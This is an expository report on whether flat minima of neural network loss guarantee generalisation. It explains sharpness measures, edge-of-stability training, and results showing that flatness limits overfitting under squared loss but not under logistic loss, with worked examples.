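# Why flat minima alone do not guarantee generalisation

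## What flatness is and why it was thought to signal good generalisation

A flat minimum is a setting of a machine learning model's parameters at which the model fits its training examples well and keeps fitting them when the parameters change a little. At a sharp minimum the model fits just as well, but a small change in the parameters ruins the fit. Since the 1990s many researchers have taken flatness as a sign that a model will also do well on examples it has never seen. Modern neural networks have enough parameters to fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that they will do well on new examples. Flatness is appealing because it seems to offer further evidence and can be measured without collecting new data.

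### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A model f maps an input x to an output z = f(x), and a loss function ℓ(z, y) compares that output with the recorded label y. The training loss, L, is the average loss over the n training examples. The population risk is the expected loss on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training loss, and the excess risk is the model's population risk minus that of the best possible predictor.

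An interpolating solution fits every training label exactly. It may still generalise well if the labels are clean and the model predicts sensible values between the training points. A memorising network is an interpolating solution that fits each training point separately and has learned nothing usable elsewhere. Researchers cannot tell these two cases apart by training loss, but they hoped to do so by flatness.

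The two loss functions that matter most here are squared loss, ½(z − y)², which suits numerical labels, and logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), which suits labels that are either +1 or −1. With logistic loss, the sign of z is the model's prediction and its absolute value is the model's confidence. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so an interpolating solution in this case is one that drives the training loss towards zero by making its correct outputs ever larger in absolute value.

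Much of the theory concerns a very small network, the one that Qiao and Wang studied in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025). Its input is a single number and it has one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = v₁·max(0, u₁x + b₁) + … + vₖ·max(0, uₖx + bₖ) + c

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit contributes zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so the network's graph is a chain of straight segments that meet at the thresholds. With enough units, the graph can pass through any n points with distinct inputs, whatever their labels.

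### Three measures of flatness

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, which is a direction in parameter space. Moving a distance r from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr².

The most common measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue λ of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. Here, "sharpness" means this number, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Another measure is the trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues, which determines how much the loss rises on average under small random nudges. A third measure uses no derivatives and takes the highest loss anywhere within a ball of radius ε around the solution. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize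 For Deep Nets*, note that for a small ball this measure depends on the largest eigenvalue, since the loss rises by at most about ½λε².

These measures can rank two solutions in opposite orders. In a model with a million parameters, a solution with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the rest has a sharpness of 100 and a trace of 100. A solution with curvature 0.01 in every direction has a sharpness of 0.01 and a trace of 10,000. The second solution is much flatter by sharpness but much less flat by trace, so a theorem about one measure does not automatically apply to another.

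### What the Hessian consists of

For each training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters, and Kᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of that output. The chain rule then splits the Hessian into two averages:

H = (1/n) Σ ℓ″(zᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ ℓ′(zᵢ) Kᵢ

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The outer-product term, built from the gᵢgᵢᵀ, depends on how strongly the parameters affect the output and on the curvature of the loss there. The term with the Kᵢ depends on how steep the loss still is. In practice the outer-product term tends to dominate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the outer-product term was an excellent approximation to that of the full Hessian.

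Under squared loss, ℓ′ is the residual z − y, so the Kᵢ term is zero when the model fits the training data exactly. It is also zero for any model whose output is linear in its parameters, because then Kᵢ itself is zero. Since ℓ″ = 1 everywhere under squared loss, the outer-product term is zero only if every training output has zero derivative with respect to every parameter. In the small network, the derivative with respect to the output bias c is always 1, which alone keeps the sharpness at 1 or above.

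For logistic loss, by contrast, ℓ″ = p(1 − p) and |ℓ′| = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Both approach zero as a correct prediction becomes more confident. An output of 0 gives ℓ″ = 0.25, a correct output of size 5 gives about 0.007, and a correct output of size 10 gives about 0.00005. Both parts of the Hessian can therefore shrink together without the network becoming any simpler. For confident mistakes, ℓ″ still approaches zero, but |ℓ′| stays close to 1.

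### Why the step size caps the sharpness

Flatness would be a curiosity if training had no tendency to produce it. Gradient descent does have one, and the reason takes a few lines. The method repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters θ, where η is the step size. Close to a minimum θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), so one step gives

θ(new) − θ* ≈ (I − ηH)(θ(old) − θ*)

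Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the parameters jump back and forth across the minimum, landing farther from it each time. If λ is between 0 and 2/η, the error does not grow. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures 20 and 1. With a step size η of 0.09, the limit 2/η is about 22, so the method converges, and each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8. Raising the step size to 0.11 lowers the limit to about 18 and changes the factor to −1.2, so the method diverges.

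Gradient descent can settle only at points where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which are called stable solutions. The derivation assumes an exactly quadratic loss, which no neural network has, so it is not obvious that the threshold matters in real training.

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, and tracked the sharpness. While the sharpness was below 2/η, where η is the step size, it tended to keep rising. One run used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The approximation also predicts that training will diverge, but the loss kept falling,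 unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. This behaviour is called the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size partway through from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

The threshold therefore acts as a ceiling on sharpness that the person running the training can set. When the steps were so small that instability never arose, the sharpness of a VGG network (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. In the usual practice of training on small random batches, sharpness does not plateau at 2/η. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that the noise from small batches typically keeps it lower. They also report a later explanation of why training at the threshold does not diverge, in which the cubic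 terms of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out, push the parameters back towards flatter regions.

None of this concerns performance on new data yet, and Cohen and colleagues state in a footnote that they claim no connection between sharpness and generalisation. Such a connection would be appealing because, if every solution under the ceiling did well on new data, one could get good generalisation by increasing the step size.

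### Where the belief came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its classic form in *Flat Minima* (1997), after an earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument for flat minima uses the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. Weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one without losing the fit.

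Hochreiter and Schmidhuber quantified this. They drew a box around a given set of weights, extending it along each axis as far as the error stayed tolerable. If Δ is the half-width of the box for one weight, describing that weight takes −log Δ bits, so doubling Δ reduces the description by one bit. Their algorithm minimised training error plus the total number of bits for all the weights. They tried it on a classification task with 200 noisy training points, where the noise kept any method from getting below 9.27% errors. In ten runs, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while the flat-minimum search ended between 0 and 0.25 points above it.

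That is a good result, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to flatness. The search also switched off all but one of the hidden units and removed an irrelevant input, and a network that small can't overfit much, however one measures its curvature. The theory also depends on a "closeness assumption" that every minimum of the training error lies near some setting of the weights that models the true source well. This may have been reasonable for the networks of 1994, but a network that memorises its training data is at a minimum that need not be near any such setting.

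The idea became popular in deep learning some twenty years later because of a problem with large-batch training. Large batches spread training well over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that the resulting models did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. Nearly all the runs ended with training accuracy around 99% or higher. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on every network, and the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points (98.03% against 97.81%) to 5.3 points (63.08% against 57.81%).

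They measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss, much like the ball measure above. Large-batch solutions were sharper in every case, mostly by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. They attributed this to the noise in gradients computed from few examples, which pushes the parameters out of narrow basins until they reach one wide enough to hold them, whereas large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

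The contrast within each network is striking, but across networks sharpness is a poor guide to how much test accuracy is lost. The network with the smallest loss in test accuracy had large-batch solutions about 170 times sharper than its small-batch ones, whereas another lost 3.1 points with large-batch solutions only about 9 times sharper. The comparison is rough because the networks had different architectures and were trained on different data, but a given increase in sharpness does not seem to produce a fixed loss of accuracy.

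The later paper *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments that trace it to the number of weight updates. A run with large batches makes fewer updates in the same number of passes over the data, and the gap disappears once the number of updates is adjusted. The survey also describes training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy after changes to the step-size schedule. Large batches therefore do not in themselves cause the gap, but sharpness may still matter, because the adjusted runs may well have ended in flatter minima.

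Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) challenged this belief more directly in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. On two standard image datasets, they found that flatness correlated considerably less well with test accuracy for some popular variants of stochastic gradient descent than for the plain version. These variants included Entropy-SGD, which was designed to steer training towards flat minima. The belief persists, however. Huang and Deng call it a heuristic and warn that the usual measures of flatness are fragile, but they conclude that evidence from training dynamics supports the flat-minima account on the whole.

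### Correlation, existence and guarantee

People who disagree about flat minima are often defending different claims. The claim that flatter solutions tend to generalise better is about the solutions that training actually finds, and a single exception does not refute it. Showing that sharp solutions can generalise takes only one example. The claim that every flat solution generalises is a guarantee, so one flat solution that fails on new data refutes it.

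This report is about the guarantee, the only one of these statements that would let someone measure the sharpness of a single trained model and draw a safe conclusion about that model. Qiao and Wang have shown that it fails under logistic loss, where a network can memorise any labels and still be arbitrarily flat. The known repairs tend to require something besides flatness, such as a bound on the size of the weights. They also distinguish this failure from the better-known finding by Dinh and colleagues that sharp solutions can generalise, which does not contradict the guarantee.

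### Rescaling the layers

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can multiply the weights and any biases going into the hidden units by a positive number α and divide the weights coming out of them by α. The network still computes the same function, because max(0, αt) = α·max(0, t), so its population risk is unchanged. But the Hessian block for the incoming weights and biases is divided by α², and the block for the outgoing weights is multiplied by α².

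The smallest case has one unit, f(x) = v·max(0, ux), and one training point with x = 1 and y = 1. Under squared loss the fit is exact whenever u is positive and uv = 1. Because the residual is zero, only the outer-product term of the Hessian remains, and its one non-zero eigenvalue is u² + v². With u = v = 1 the sharpness is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1 it is 100.01, and with u = 100 and v = 0.01 it is just over 10,000. Any good solution with a non-zero Hessian therefore has other solutions that predict exactly as well and are as sharp as one likes, so high sharpness does not prove that a model is bad.

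Rescaling can lower the sharpness only so far. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product, so u² + v² ≥ 2uv = 2, and no choice of α gives a lower sharpness than the balanced solution. The same reasoning covers larger networks. Let A and B be the largest eigenvalues of the first-layer and second-layer blocks at a minimum before rescaling. Afterwards the sharpness is at least the larger of A/α² and Bα², which is at least their average, which is at least √(AB). Unless one of the blocks was zero, rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but cannot push it below √(AB). It can therefore make a good flat network look sharp, but it cannot make a sharp memorising network arbitrarily flat. Qiao and Wang point out that a counterexample to the guarantee has to come from something other than rescaling.

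Rescaling also makes other measures of flatness unreliable. Dinh and colleagues interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. They show that every non-trivial minimum of such a network has infinite volume, so this measure cannot distinguish between them. The ball measure fails once the first layer's weights are small enough to fit inside the ball. The ball then contains a point where that layer is zero and the network outputs a constant, so the measured sharpness is high however good the original function was.

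It is less clear how much this weakens the claim that flatness correlates with generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks in the middle of training and then continued training, the flatness quickly returned to a typical value, so training tends not to stay at the artificially sharp versions. Other researchers have tried to remove the problem by multiplying each layer's eigenvalues by the squared size of that layer's weights. This cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers, but rescaling individual units can still change the result.

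The floor holds for the ordinary way of writing down a network. Weight normalisation, a common alternative, stores each weight vector as a length s and a separate vector that supplies only the direction. Lengthening the direction vector leaves the function unchanged but flattens the loss along that vector's coordinates without limit, whether or not the function generalises well. A guarantee for flat solutions is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the coordinates. Qiao and Wang use the plain weights and biases of the two-layer network and measure flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

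## Squared loss with one input: where flatness does rule out overfitting

For the small ReLU network with a single numerical input, flatness under squared loss does limit overfitting. The graph of a network that memorises noisy labels bends sharply at almost every training point, and those bends raise the sharpness whichever weights produce them. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) proved this as an inequality for networks that fit their training data exactly. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for an exact fit and derived bounds on the error.

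### How bends in the graph raise the sharpness

Knots are the points where the straight segments of the network's graph meet. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v changes the slope at its knot by |uv| in absolute value. The roughness of f is the integral of |f″(x)|, which here is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the knots. A straight line has roughness 0, and a tent with slope 2 going up and −2 going down has roughness 4.

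If the network fits every label, the Hessian reduces to its outer-product term, H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output at training point i. For any unit vector q, the sharpness is at least qᵀHq, the average of (gᵢ·q)² over the training points. This is at least (ḡ·q)², where ḡ is the average of the gᵢ, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. Taking q in the direction of ḡ shows that the sharpness is at least |ḡ|².

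Each parameter adds the square of its own entry to |ḡ|². The output bias c has derivative 1 at every training point, so it adds 1. Now take a hidden unit that is active, meaning non-zero, on a fraction p of the training inputs. Let m be the mean of those inputs and d their mean distance from the unit's knot. The average derivatives with respect to u, b and v have absolute values |v|p|m|, |v|p and |u|pd, so the unit adds

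v²p²(1 + m²) + u²p²d² ≥ 2|uv| · p²d√(1 + m²)

The last step is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which also gave the floor on sharpness under rescaling. The weights now appear only through |uv|, the change of slope, and rescaling leaves that unchanged. Adding up all the units gives the central inequality:

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| w(x) dx

Here w(x) is the smaller of two values of p²d√(1 + m²) for a unit with its knot at x, one for a unit active to the left of the knot and one for a unit active to the right. If several units share a knot, their changes of slope may partly cancel, which makes the integral smaller. A stable solution has sharpness of at most 2/η, where η is the step size, so its weighted roughness ∫|f″|w is at most 1/η − 1/2.

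### Why the weight vanishes at the edges

The weight depends on how many training points a bend affects and how far they lie from it. For data spread evenly over [−1, 1], w is about 0.14 at the centre, 0.02 at x = 0.5 and 0.0002 at x = 0.9. A unit whose knot is near the right-hand edge can be active on only the few points beyond it, which are close to the knot, so p and d are both small. Because p is squared, w shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance to the edge. Outside the range of the data, w is zero and the graph may bend without limit.

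An odd label in the middle of the data can raise the lower bound on sharpness far more than one at the end. Suppose that 100 evenly spaced points all have label 0 except one, which has label 1. If the odd label is in the middle, the straight-line fit needs a spike with a total slope change of 198, which adds about 53 to the bound. If it belongs to the last point, the fit needs only a single bend with a slope change of 49.5, which adds about 0.0003. The actual increase in sharpness is also small in this case, because a unit that is active on one point enters only one of the 100 terms in the Hessian. With balanced weights, the largest eigenvalue of that unit's own block is about 0.03, so a flat network can memorise labels at the ends of the data.

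### Ten and a hundred alternating labels

Take n evenly spaced points on [−1, 1] with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. Neighbouring inputs are 2/(n − 1) apart and their labels differ by 2, so the straight segments between them have slopes of n − 1 and −(n − 1) in turn. At each of the n − 2 interior points the slope changes by 2(n − 1), so the roughness is

2(n − 1)(n − 2)

This is 144 for n = 10 and 19,404 for n = 100. Weighting each bend by w and applying the central inequality gives a sharpness of at least 13.9 for ten points and about 1,450 for a hundred. Gradient descent can settle on the fit only if the step size is at most 0.14 in one case and 0.0014 in the other. (The knots of this fit lie on the training inputs, where the loss has no unique Hessian, but Mulayoff and colleagues show that the inequality still holds for the largest sharpness among the regions that meet there.)

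Choosing a different curve through the same points doesn't help much. Any fit must somewhere reach a slope of at least n − 1 in each rising gap and at most −(n − 1) in each falling one, so its roughness is at least that of the straight-line fit. A curve could bend slightly closer to the edges, where w is smaller. But w is at least 1/64 in the middle half of the data, so the bends there alone give any network that fits the hundred labels a sharpness of at least 298.

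Alternating labels give the greatest roughness possible with labels of +1 and −1. Labels chosen by coin flip give half that roughness on average, which still grows with n². But if the labels come without noise from the tent described above, an exact fit with roughness 4 exists for any number of points. With enough data, a limit on sharpness therefore excludes memorisation but still allows a simple pattern. With few points it excludes little. At a step size of 0.01, for example, the inequality rules out the fit that joins alternating labels with straight lines only once there are about 40 points.

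Mulayoff and colleagues also tested the effect of the step size by training a network with 80 hidden units on ten random points, always from the same starting weights. They obtained exact fits for 183 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5. The fits became smoother as the step size grew, especially near the centre of the data, and their sharpness was almost exactly at the limit 2/η. A fit from a large step size was flat in the centre but bent strongly outside the data, where w is zero.

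In further runs with moderate starting weights, the step size changed the result only above a threshold. Below it, training always ended at the same minimum, which was flat enough to be stable at all of those step sizes. The inequality limits how rough a stable solution can be, but a small step size does not force the solution to be rough.

### Networks that do not fit every label

An exact fit to noisy labels is usually the wrong goal. At the training inputs, it differs from the true function by exactly the noise, and more data does not reduce this error. Joshi et al. (2024), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied how the exact fits with the smallest weights perform on new inputs. They found that the harm was limited in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. A theory that covers only exact fits therefore leaves out the solutions one would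 usually want.

When the fit isn't exact, the Hessian also includes the term (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − yᵢ)Kᵢ, where Kᵢ holds the second derivatives of the output. Qiao and colleagues show that this term can't be very negative. If it could, it might cancel the contribution of the bends and make a rough function look flat. As long as no knot lies on a training input, an active unit adds v(ux + b) to the output. Its only non-zero second derivatives are x (with respect to u and v) and 1 (with respect to b and v), neither of which contains a weight.

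The eigenvalues of Kᵢ therefore stay between −2M and 2M for inputs in [−M, M], where M is at least 1, however large the network or its weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the whole term by the size of the residuals, and the result is

∫ |f″(x)| w(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + M√(2L)

where L is the training loss. This reduces to the earlier bound when L is zero. The number of hidden units does not appear in it. Nor does the solution have to be a minimum, because the argument uses only the fact that the sharpness is at most 2/η. It therefore also covers a run that is still moving about near the edge of stability, with a slightly smaller η to allow for any overshoot.

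The same paper extends the alternating example to random noise, where the true function is zero and each label is pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Most of the n points then force a change of order σn in the slope of any exact fit, so with high probability the fit's sharpness is at least of order σn². Gradient descent can settle on such a fit only if its step size is at most of order 1/(σn²). At a fixed step size, no exact fit is stable once the noisy data set is large enough, no matter how many hidden units the network has.

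### From limited roughness to small error

Ruling out exact fits does not show that the remaining solutions predict well, so Qiao and colleagues also count how many essentially different functions satisfy the roughness limit. On an interval where w stays above a positive constant, a limit on weighted roughness also limits ordinary roughness. A list of N functions can then approximate every permitted function to within ε, with log N of order ε^(−1/2).

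The population risk and the training loss differ by at most about √(log N / n), which is ε^(−1/4)n^(−1/2), for all the functions on the list simultaneously. Replacing the trained network with its nearest neighbour on the list adds an error of about ε. The two errors balance when ε is n^(−2/5), so the generalisation gap on the interval shrinks at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

This result requires independent draws from a single distribution, labels and network outputs within a fixed range, and no knots on training inputs. It requires nothing about how the labels depend on the inputs, so they may be pure noise. But a small generalisation gap means only that the training loss is a fair estimate of the population risk, and both may be high. To bound the error itself, Qiao and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed and add further conditions:

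- The labels are a true function f₀ plus independent Gaussian noise, and the roughness of f₀ is within the limit that the step size allows.
- The network's training loss is no higher than that of f₀, both overall and on the interval.
- Every parameter of the network is smaller in absolute value than some fixed constant.

Under these conditions, the mean squared difference between the network and f₀ at the training inputs in the interval is at most of order n^(−4/5), again up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training points in the interval. Ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about six. No method can achieve a better rate for every function of limited roughness, and the network achieves it without weight decay or early stopping. This theorem covers only new labels at the training inputs, while the result about the generalisation gap also covers new inputs.

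An exact fit meets the condition on the training loss because its loss is zero, and only the limit on sharpness excludes that fit. But the same limit can prevent the network from meeting the loss condition if the step size is so large that no stable solution can follow f₀. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds a solution that satisfies both the loss condition and the sharpness limit.

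The constants are also loose. For inputs drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the proof guarantees only that w is at least 1/4,320 between −2/3 and 2/3, so the limit on ordinary roughness there is 4,320 times the limit on weighted roughness. The actual value of w at the ends of that interval is closer to 1/170. In numerical checks with 1,000 points from each of four distributions, w was at least 0.002 on an interval that held at least 65% of the points. The theorem is better evidence about how the error shrinks with more data than about the error of any one trained network.

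### Varying the step size on noisy data

Qiao and colleagues filled part of the gap with experiments. The true function was a tent with slopes 2 and −2. They sampled it at 30 evenly spaced inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the tent's height. They then trained a network with 100 hidden units at various step sizes.

At a step size of 0.4, the network learned a simple graph with few knots. As the step size fell towards 0.01, more of the hidden units took on distinct roles, the graph gained knots, and it began to follow the noise. The error relative to the true function was U-shaped, because very large steps gave a graph too simple to match the tent and very small ones led to overfitting. The step size therefore acted like the roughness penalty in classical curve fitting, and it needed tuning in the same way.

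The runs also supported two of the theorem's assumptions. After a few iterations, the training loss appeared to be low enough at the step sizes tested, and no knot landed exactly on a training input. With large steps, most knots ended up outside the range of the data, where they no longer bend the graph between training points. This is only one small problem with a known answer, but it shows that the mechanism in the proof also occurs in actual training.

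### Where the argument needs its assumptions

The guarantee is restricted to an interior interval because of the weight w. Near the ends of the data, a bound on weighted roughness still allows very large changes of slope, so it does not give a useful bound on ordinary roughness. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for the whole data range and for networks with many inputs, but at slower rates.

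Having only one input matters because each hidden unit is then active on everything to one side of its knot. A bend in the middle of the data therefore always affects a large share of the training points, which is why it adds so much sharpness. With many inputs, a unit can more easily be active on only a few points and fit them with large weights while adding little sharpness.

The first step of the argument uses squared loss, because its constant second derivative gives each training point full weight in the Hessian whatever the network predicts there. Under logistic loss, a point with a confident prediction has almost no weight. If every prediction is confident, even the 1 that the output bias adds to the lower bound shrinks towards zero. Qiao and Wang recover a version of the inequality for points where predictions stay uncertain.

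## Logistic loss with one input: a network that memorises any labels and is as flat as one likes

Under squared loss, a network fits a label of +1 only by outputting exactly 1. Logistic loss has no such target. For a label of +1, an output of 20 is better than an output of 10, and the curvature of the loss is about 22,000 times smaller there. Qiao and Wang built a counterexample on this difference. Take n evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1 and label each one +1 or −1 in any way at all. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for every γ > 0, some two-layer ReLU network outputs γ at every input labelled +1 and −γ at every input labelled −1, and that its sharpness is at most a constant times

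(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The exponential factor shrinks much faster than γ grows, so a large enough γ brings the sharpness as close to zero as one likes. The training loss, log(1 + e^(−γ)), also goes to zero as γ grows. The bound is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or come from coin flips.

### Scaling up a linear classifier

The same effect appears in logistic regression, where the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x. Because this output is linear in w, the Hessian has only its outer-product term:

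H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label of point i. Suppose the data are linearly separable, which means that some w gives the output for every training point the correct sign. Multiplying this w by s > 1 multiplies every output by s. No signs change, so the model classifies every input as before, but each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) shrinks exponentially as s grows.

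With two training points, x = 1 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1, the Hessian is the single number p(1 − p). It falls from 0.20 at w = 1 to 0.000045 at w = 10. Both models classify every input the same way, so they have the same error rate despite their different sharpness.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* that the sharpness never exceeds the training loss if no input vector is longer than 1. This follows from p(1 − p) ≤ 1 − p ≤ −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a point's correct label and −log p is the loss on that point. On separable data, any method that drives the training loss to zero therefore also drives the sharpness to zero. Because this flattening slows gradient descent, they make each step roughly inversely proportional to the current loss.

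Strictly speaking, these flat points are not minima. On separable data no finite w is a minimum, because moving further in a separating direction lowers the loss on every point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, the length of w grows without limit. After t steps it is roughly proportional to log t, and the loss has fallen like 1/t. The direction of w converges more slowly than the loss, to the separator that keeps the nearest training points as far away as possible. The minimum is therefore reached only in the limit of infinite w, but sharpness can be measured only at finite w, where it can be as close to zero as one likes.

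Granziol (2020) had already argued in *Flatness is a False Friend* that the same should happen in neural networks. Under cross-entropy, the version of logistic loss for several classes, the Hessian at low loss behaves like a polynomial in the weights times a decaying exponential. The exponential decays faster than the polynomial grows, so the Hessian shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it should make solutions sharper even when it improves generalisation.

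Granziol tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, first without weight decay and then with two strengths of it. Validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94% and then 94.08%, while sharpness rose from 12.26 to 14.17 and then 15.84. The total gain is only 30 images out of 5,000, but the problem is convex, so runs ending in separate valleys cannot explain the difference. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, weight decay raised accuracy more, from 94.4% to 96.7%, and also increased sharpness.

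None of this gives a flat linear model that has memorised noise, because noisy labels usually make the data non-separable when the model has few inputs. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that the loss then has a single minimum at finite weights. The linear model can't fit such labels, so its weights don't grow to infinity. A ReLU network with enough hidden units, however, can fit any labels.

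### Why both parts of the Hessian vanish

Qiao and Wang construct a network whose output at every training point has the correct sign and magnitude γ. At each of these points, 1 − p is therefore 1/(1 + e^γ), which is less than e^(−γ), and p(1 − p) is smaller still. These two factors multiply the two terms of the Hessian. The rest of the proof shows that nothing else in those terms grows fast enough to offset these small factors.

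As under squared loss, the eigenvalues of each Kᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of the output, are at most 2 in absolute value for inputs between −1 and 1, however large the weights. The term with the Kᵢ therefore adds at most 2e^(−γ) to the sharpness.

In the outer-product term, the largest eigenvalue of gᵢgᵢᵀ is |gᵢ|², where gᵢ is the gradient of the output at point i. An average can't exceed its largest member, so this term adds at most e^(−γ) times the largest |gᵢ|². How large the gradients must be depends on how abruptly the graph has to turn:

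1. Neighbouring inputs are 2/(n − 1) apart, and their outputs differ by up to 2γ. The slopes therefore reach (n − 1)γ in size, and the slope changes by up to about 2(n − 1)γ at a knot.
2. Each hidden unit changes the slope by |uv|. Qiao and Wang give every v the size √(nγ), which leaves every u with a size of at most about 2√(nγ).
3. The derivatives of the output with respect to u, v and the unit's bias b are then all at most a constant times √(nγ). Each unit adds at most a constant times nγ to |gᵢ|², and n units add at most a constant times n²γ. The output bias adds 1.

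The knots lie slightly to one side of the training inputs so that the loss has second derivatives there. The sharpness is at most about (18n²γ + 3)e^(−γ).

Memorising a hundred alternating labels requires a sharpness of at least 298 under squared loss. Under logistic loss, a network that outputs ±γ at the same inputs, with γ = 20, can memorise them with a sharpness below 0.01. More data does little to prevent this. The sharpness grows like n² but falls exponentially in γ, so the γ needed for a given sharpness grows only like 2 log n. For a million labels, a sharpness below 0.01 requires a γ of about 39.

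### Three points worked by hand

The smallest interesting case has inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. Two hidden units are enough:

f(x) = γ − 4γ·max(0, x + ½) + 12γ·max(0, x − ½)

The graph stays at γ until x = −½ and then falls with slope −4γ. It passes through −γ at x = 0, reaches its minimum of −3γ at x = ½, and then rises with slope 8γ to γ at x = 1. All three outputs have the correct sign and magnitude γ.

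Now give each unit incoming and outgoing weights of equal size. The first unit has u = 2√γ, v = −2√γ and b = √γ. The second has u = v = √(12γ) and b = −√(3γ). An active unit adds v²x² + v² + (ux + b)² to the squared gradient at x, and the output bias adds 1:

- At x = −1 neither unit is active, so the squared gradient is 1.
- At x = 0 only the first unit is active. It adds 0 + 4γ + γ, for a total of 5γ + 1.
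- At x = 1 the first unit adds 4γ + 4γ + 9γ and the second adds 12γ + 12γ + 3γ, for a total of 44γ + 1.

The eigenvalues of Kᵢ are at most √(1 + x²) in size, which is about 1.4 at the outer points. The sharpness is therefore at most about (44γ + 2.4)e^(−γ). This bound is roughly three times too high at large γ because it treats all three points like x = 1, but computing the eigenvalue exactly leads to the same conclusion.

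Suppose the labels are coin flips. At any of the three inputs, a new label matches the training label half the time, giving a loss near 0, and differs half the time, giving a loss of about γ. The network's expected loss on new data is therefore about γ/2. The best predictor outputs 0 everywhere and has an expected loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

| γ | Training loss | Upper bound on sharpness | Actual sharpness | Expected loss on fresh labels |
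|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 17 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0000006 | 10.0 |

The sharpness rises to a peak of about 3.4 near γ = 1.5 and then falls, while the expected loss on fresh labels keeps growing. The roughness of the graph is 16γ, so past the peak the function becomes rougher as the landscape around it becomes flatter. The expected loss is slightly higher on new inputs than on fresh labels at the old inputs, because the function dips to −3γ. It is about 0.59γ if the new inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

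Choosing the flattest model would be a bad rule here. The best predictor outputs 0, where logistic loss curves most. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at every point, the output bias alone gives any network computing this predictor a sharpness of at least 0.25. The memorising network with γ = 10 is more than 30 times flatter than any such network.

A straight line fitted to the same three labels also does far better than the memorising network. At its minimum, the line is horizontal and gives +1 a probability of two thirds. The sharpness there is 0.22, and the expected loss on fresh labels is 0.75.

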